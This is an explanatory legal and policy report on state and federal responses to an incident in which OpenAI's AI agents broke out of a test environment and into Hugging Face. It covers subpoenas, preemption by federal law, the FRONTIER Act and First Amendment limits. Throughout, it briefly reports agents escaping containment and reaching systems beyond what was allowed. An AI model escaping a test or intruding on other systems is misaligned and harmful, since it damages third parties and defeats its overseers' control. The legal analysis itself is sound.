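When Alabama's Attorney General announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August 2026, he described an investigation into the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". He wrote that the investigation "seeks to discover whether" OpenAI had violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. He treated the lack of oversight and safeguards as settled but left open whether OpenAI had broken the law, although he also said he was trying to "uncover the facts".

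"Complete lack" was also a poor description, because OpenAI had run the test in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. That safeguard failed, so "inadequate" would have been a fair allegation. The missed June alert, which OpenAI disclosed two days after Alabama's announcement, was worse for the company in some ways, but it showed poor oversight rather than none.

The attorney general also referred to OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" and asked only whether this was illegal. No court had decided whether OpenAI was unable or unwilling to do so, which a reader could easily miss. He wrote that OpenAI had "unleashed" the model, implying a deliberate release, which the company denies. He also called the request to stop testing a "demand", though the fifteen attorneys general had used that word only for the protection of employees.

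An accurate version would have been almost as short: Alabama has ordered OpenAI to produce records so the state can find out whether the company's safeguards were adequate and whether the company broke the law.

### What the professional rules allow

Attorneys general are lawyers, and most states base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Rule 3.6 prohibits a lawyer involved in a case or investigation from making public statements that have a "substantial likelihood of materially prejudicing" a legal proceeding. Lawyers can still say that an investigation is under way, describe the claim and repeat what is in public records. In *Gentile v. State Bar of Nevada* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment allows states to use this standard, but it overturned the lawyer's discipline because Nevada's rule was too vague.

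Rule 3.8 is stricter but applies to prosecutors in criminal cases. They must avoid comments that are substantially likely to increase public condemnation of the accused, unless the comments inform the public about the prosecutor's work and serve a legitimate law enforcement purpose. The rule could apply to Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI if prosecutors file charges, but Alabama's investigation is civil.

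Alabama's release probably did not break Rule 3.6. The state had not sued, any jury was probably years away, and civil trials are less sensitive to publicity than criminal ones. The rule is meant to protect trials, so it does little for a company whose customers read an exaggerated accusation and leave. Some legal risk remains, because the US Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Fitzsimmons* (1993) that prosecutors do not have the same absolute immunity for statements to the press as for their work in court.

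### When the lack of a finding proves nothing

The lack of a court ruling against a company also does not show that it did nothing wrong. The New Mexico jury did not find three of the 29 statements misleading, but this means only that the state had not proved its case on those three, which could still have been untrue.

Even a criminal acquittal does not always prevent a later civil case. In *United States v. One Assortment of 89 Firearms* (1984), a jury had acquitted a man of dealing in guns without a license. The US Supreme Court still allowed the government to seek forfeiture of the guns, because the acquittal showed only that jurors had a reasonable doubt. When the SEC closes an investigation without acting, it sends a standard letter warning the recipient not to treat the decision as exoneration.

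California officials said the Hugging Face intrusion fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. That statement also clears OpenAI only of breaching that law's reporting duty, and the state sued OpenAI over the same intrusion under other laws.

### Where the accusations against OpenAI stand

OpenAI accepts that its agents broke into Hugging Face and that it ran the test without its usual filters against high-risk hacking. It has not accepted that it broke any law, and as of early December 2026 no court or agency appears to have made a finding on any of these accusations.

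| Accusation | Furthest step so far | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| It ran hacking tests without reasonable controls | Letter from fifteen attorneys general | Says some early signals could have led it to respond sooner |
| Its conduct over the intrusion violated Alabama consumer protection law | Subpoena | Has no complaint to answer yet |
| It tested ChatGPT inadequately and misrepresented its safety | Florida's complaint and request for a temporary injunction | Has denied liability in private lawsuits over a related shooting |
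| It endangered the public by repeatedly losing control of its agents | California's complaint | Says the state has singled it out for a problem across the industry |
| It obstructed California's investigation | California's complaint | Says it engaged constructively |
| It released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required | Public allegation by the Midas Project | Says it complied |
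| Its exit agreements discouraged reports to the SEC | Whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC | Says its policy protected such reports |
| It destroyed ChatGPT logs that news organizations needed | Motion for sanctions in federal court | Says the news organizations are rewriting history |

The 42 attorneys general who subpoenaed OpenAI in June have asked it for information but have not filed a complaint against it.

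Florida's request for an injunction could produce one of the first rulings. Judges often decide such requests on written statements and incomplete evidence, so OpenAI could lose on the injunction and still win at trial.

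## The December 2025 executive order and other limits on state action

A state with strong evidence against OpenAI could still lose if federal law blocked its claim, because valid federal law displaces conflicting state law (preemption). The US Constitution also limits what states can do, even on subjects where Congress has passed no laws. President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but a year later California's SB 53 was still in force, and New York and Illinois were about to start enforcing similar laws.

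### What the order directs

In the order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump argues that fifty sets of rules burden AI companies, especially start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. He wants Congress to create a "minimally burdensome national standard". In the meantime, he gave federal officials several jobs:

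- The US attorney general, who heads the Justice Department, had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force. Suing states over their AI laws is its "sole responsibility".
- The secretary of commerce had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and to make states that have them ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- Other agencies have to consider withholding grants from states with such laws unless they promise not to enforce them while they receive the money.
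- The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to open a proceeding on a federal reporting standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
- The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI models change truthful answers.

Trump singles out only one law, a Colorado act on discrimination by algorithms. The FCC's task is a more direct threat to rules on safety testing, because SB 53 consists mostly of disclosure and reporting duties. The commerce secretary's list must also include laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. General consumer protection statutes are a less likely target, since the order concerns "State AI laws" and those statutes cover every kind of business.

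### Why an order cannot displace state law

The Constitution makes federal statutes and treaties supreme over state law, but not executive orders, which are instructions from the president to federal officials. President George W. Bush directed state courts to reconsider the convictions of certain Mexican citizens, to comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the US Supreme Court held that the president could not override the state's procedural rules on his own.

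A federal agency can displace state law by regulation only if Congress gave it power over the subject. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" unless Congress gives it power. Congress gave the FCC authority over communications by wire and radio. The commission would have trouble arguing that this authority covers a hacking test run on a developer's own computers.

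The FTC appears to have gone further than the FCC. On 1 July 2026, almost four months after Trump's deadline, it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the commission warned companies not to "alter or steer" a model's answers to comply with such laws.

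The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. At a minimum, a policy statement lacks the force of a regulation because it only explains how an agency interprets the law. Even if a court accepted the theory, it would have little effect on a testing rule, because a developer can isolate a test environment or report an escape without changing any answer its model gives to a customer.

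Trump also told his advisers to draft legislation that would preempt state AI laws, which would be unnecessary if the order could do it.

### Lawsuits, grants and political pressure

The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over Colorado's act. Before any court ruled, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a lighter law based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". A federal lawsuit can therefore help weaken a state law without a judge finding it invalid. However, Colorado had already postponed the act once, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason for the change.

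In August the department supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. A federal judge was then considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Neither case concerns the testing of frontier models.

The order threatens the part of a state's federal broadband grant that is left after the state has paid to build networks. Congress can attach conditions to grants, but under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) the conditions must be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. In that case the Court let Congress withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol, because drunk driving makes highways dangerous. The connection between broadband and AI safety reports is much looser. Trump seems to have expected this objection, since he required the Commerce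 Department to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband projects. A state could also object that Congress never set this condition. As of early December 2026, no state appears to have lost broadband money over a frontier AI law.

Political pressure may have worked better than the legal threats. In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, failed in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then defeated a sitting senator and will join the state senate. But six months after Trump signed the order, states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

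### What Congress has considered

Congress could preempt state AI laws, which the president cannot do alone. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a national standard, but the framework is only a recommendation. The Senate had already rejected a much blunter proposal in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, after opposition that included attorneys general and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

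Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried a narrower approach in June 2026. Their 269-page draft, which Mollenkamp says focused mainly on model safety and the workforce, would have required developers to prepare risk plans and protected AI whistleblowers. It would also have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That could have suspended SB 53. Industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

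On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the same two representatives and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would apply to developers training models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold SB 53 uses. Its requirements include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the sponsors, cited the escape of OpenAI's models as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

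In exchange, section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill's savings clauses, which protect other laws from preemption, cover generally applicable law, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and states' own purchasing.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed a major change in a summary of a revised bill. Under her proposal, called "floor preemption", state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The table shows how each version would likely affect the laws that states could use against a dangerous test.

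| State law | July bill | November summary |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and incident reports under the California, New York and Illinois acts | At serious risk, unless "new" obligations means only those that states add later | Survive where they protect people better than the federal rules |
| Illinois's yearly audit | At the same risk | Survives if it is stricter than the federal audit |
| General consumer protection law | Survives as generally applicable law | Should survive |
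| General whistleblower laws, such as California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 | Survive as generally applicable law | Should survive |
| SB 53's special protection for safety employees | Unclear, because it applies only to AI developers but is not plainly in the three areas | Probably survives |

The July bill would therefore leave Alabama's subpoena and Florida's deception claims mostly unaffected. California's lawsuit over the intrusion also rests on general law. Even if the bill displaced SB 53's framework rules, a California employee outside the safety team could still report a developer for ignoring the framework required by the new federal act, because section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal statutes.

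Floor preemption would be hard to apply to a state law that is stricter than the federal law in some ways and weaker in others. For example, federal law might require developers to report an incident within five days, while a state requires a report within three days but covers fewer kinds of incident. Congress would have to decide whether a court or a federal agency compares the laws, and whether to compare whole laws or individual provisions.

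LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill in committee, with no action recorded after its introduction. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats, who won both houses in November, will then control the committees, and Trahan's revision suggests that the next version will be friendlier to the states. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks a federal standard is possible but does not expect the election to end the differences between states.

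### The case for one national rule

A frontier developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a single strict state can decide how a company works everywhere. If Florida won its request to halt the development of new models without independent guardrails, people in Oregon would lose access to those models too, although they cannot vote in Florida. National rules would also put the work of judging models in one place, which would help because few attorneys general can afford to employ people who understand how an AI agent escapes from a test environment.

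Industry groups rely more on cost. The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but most state AI laws do not regulate frontier testing. The three states that regulate it copied most of their rules from one another, so their frontier laws are a weak example of a patchwork.

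The states' main answer is that Congress has not acted. *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported in late September, after months of news about escaped agents, that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections concerned electricity costs. If a federal law had removed the states' powers in June without replacing them, California could not have enforced SB 53 against OpenAI after the July intrusion.

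The disagreement does not follow party lines. The fifteen attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August are all Republicans, and Florida's is seeking one of the most drastic court orders any state has requested against an AI company. Their actions are compatible with the wording of Trump's order because those actions rely on general law, but they make it harder to argue that only Democratic states want to restrain AI developers.

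The case for national rules is strongest for published frameworks, audits and reporting deadlines, because companies can then prepare one document instead of several. It is much weaker for investigations and lawsuits. Companies in other industries already answer to fifty state attorneys general under general consumer protection laws, and if only a federal agency could investigate, no one else could look for the problems it missed. The FRONTIER Act makes roughly this distinction.

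### The federal inquiry and the voluntary accord

The FTC also began investigating the developers. On 30 September it confirmed that it was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over risks to consumers, in an inquiry opened that summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, the federal counterpart of the states' subpoenas. Each ran to more than 50 pages, according to a person familiar with the inquiry (Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). The FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. It also planned to make executives testify.

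A deception case needs this combination of records because it lets investigators compare a company's advertising with what its staff knew. The FTC generally can't collect civil penalties for a first violation of the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but many states can, so a federal case would not make the state cases redundant. An FTC settlement also would not normally prevent a state from suing under its own law.

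Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, in separate but coordinated cases in their own courts. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* that they allege the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing. Arkansas, which signed the August letter, was one of the eight. Like Florida's similar claims, theirs concern a product people use.

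*US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that technology leaders signed an accord at the White House for the industry to regulate itself, the day before the FTC confirmed its inquiry. A voluntary accord does not displace state law, and no state can sue a company merely for leaving it. But if a company falsely told the public that it was following the accord, a state could treat the statement as deceptive, provided the promise was specific enough to be false.

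In early October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chairman co-leads, announced what Curi calls an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately. "Mandate" may be too strong a word, because a White House group can't create a legal duty without a statute or a term in a contract with a company that sells to the government. If developers complied anyway, federal officials could learn of escapes that California does not require companies to report.

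The Justice Department, which already had a task force that sues states over their AI laws, created another in November to pursue people and companies that misuse AI. According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), the new task force coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and serves as the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force.

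### Burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long read this as a limit on state laws that interfere with that commerce. Trump told his litigation task force to use this argument, but the leading case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), makes it difficult to win.

California banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in small enclosures. Almost all the farms were in other states, so the law effectively regulated how farmers in places like Iowa housed their pigs. Pork producers argued that a state may not control business outside its borders in this way, but the Supreme Court rejected that as a general rule. States may not discriminate against outside companies to protect their own, but California applied the same requirements to its own farmers.

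A developer could still rely on an older test, under which a law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The justices divided over how to apply the test in the pork case, but most did not want to abandon it. The pork producers lost even though they had estimated that compliance would raise farm costs by about 9 percent. A safety audit would probably cost a large developer a far smaller share of its revenue.

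A state would be in a strong legal position if it followed the pork law's design and required any company that sells a model to its residents to test the model in a certain way first, wherever the test takes place. A direct order to stop research in another state is easier to challenge, because in *Ross* the court distinguished California's law from one that directly regulated transactions with no connection to the state. Florida's request to stop OpenAI from developing new models is closer to that kind of regulation than a request about what OpenAI may offer in Florida. New York reduced this risk by limiting its act to models with some connection to the state. California faces the least risk because OpenAI is based there.

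### Compelled speech

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court considered a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content. X, formerly Twitter, argued that the reports forced it to take positions on contested political questions. The court agreed that the requirement was probably unconstitutional, and California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce that part of the law.

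A developer could make a similar argument about frontier AI frameworks. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and SB 53 makes a company publish its approach to that risk even if the company thinks the danger is imaginary. The argument would be stronger if companies had to adopt the state's predictions or describe their models as dangerous.

California would reply that the framework describes how a company handles its own technology, while X had to report its opinions about other people's speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are more lenient when a state requires a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services. That case concerned advertising, so a court would have to decide whether it applies to a safety document. An incident report fits the *Zauderer* description better than a framework does,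 because the date of an escape and the systems the agents reached are facts.

A rule on how to run a test, such as a requirement to disconnect the test environment from the internet, is even safer from a free-speech challenge because it regulates conduct. The agents' attack on Hugging Face was not speech either. If a court struck down the duty to publish frameworks, a state could still require developers to contain their tests, though none of the three frontier laws explicitly does so.

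### Subpoenas that punish speech

A state may not use its investigative power to punish critics. In November 2023 Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, reported that X had shown companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. The Texas attorney general opened an investigation under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and demanded the group's internal records. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the demand while the case continued, because the attorney general had probably retaliated against the group for protected journalism.

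To make this argument, a company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the state's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech caused the response. OpenAI would struggle to show the last of these, because Alabama issued its subpoena after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, which is an obvious reason to investigate and is unrelated to OpenAI's opinions. A developer would have a better claim if an attorney general subpoenaed it soon after it campaigned against a state AI bill, particularly if the official had complained about the campaign.

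Outside evaluators would have more protection than developers against demands for records. A group like METR publishes research and criticism, much as Media Matters does, and an attorney general who demanded its records after an unwelcome report would have to explain why. The FTC should also be ready to explain the demands it plans to send to outside AI organizations.

*First Choice Women's Resource Centers*, the Supreme Court decision about a New Jersey subpoena for donors' names, lets some groups take these disputes to federal court early. But the justices decided only that the organization could sue, not that the subpoena was unlawful. An ordinary complaint that a subpoena asks for too many documents does not raise the same First Amendment problem, so a developer would usually still have to bring it in state court.

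The most legally vulnerable part of Alabama's subpoena is the request for the name of everyone at OpenAI who has raised a concern about a model test. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let the state's attorney general obtain the membership list of a civil rights organization whose members faced violence and the loss of their jobs. The precedent is an imperfect fit because OpenAI's employees are not an organization formed to express a view, and Alabama says it is investigating their employer. But employees could fairly argue that the request would discourage others from raising concerns. A judge could reduce that risk by letting OpenAI produce the complaints with the names removed and requiring Alabama to give a reason before learning who wrote a particular one.
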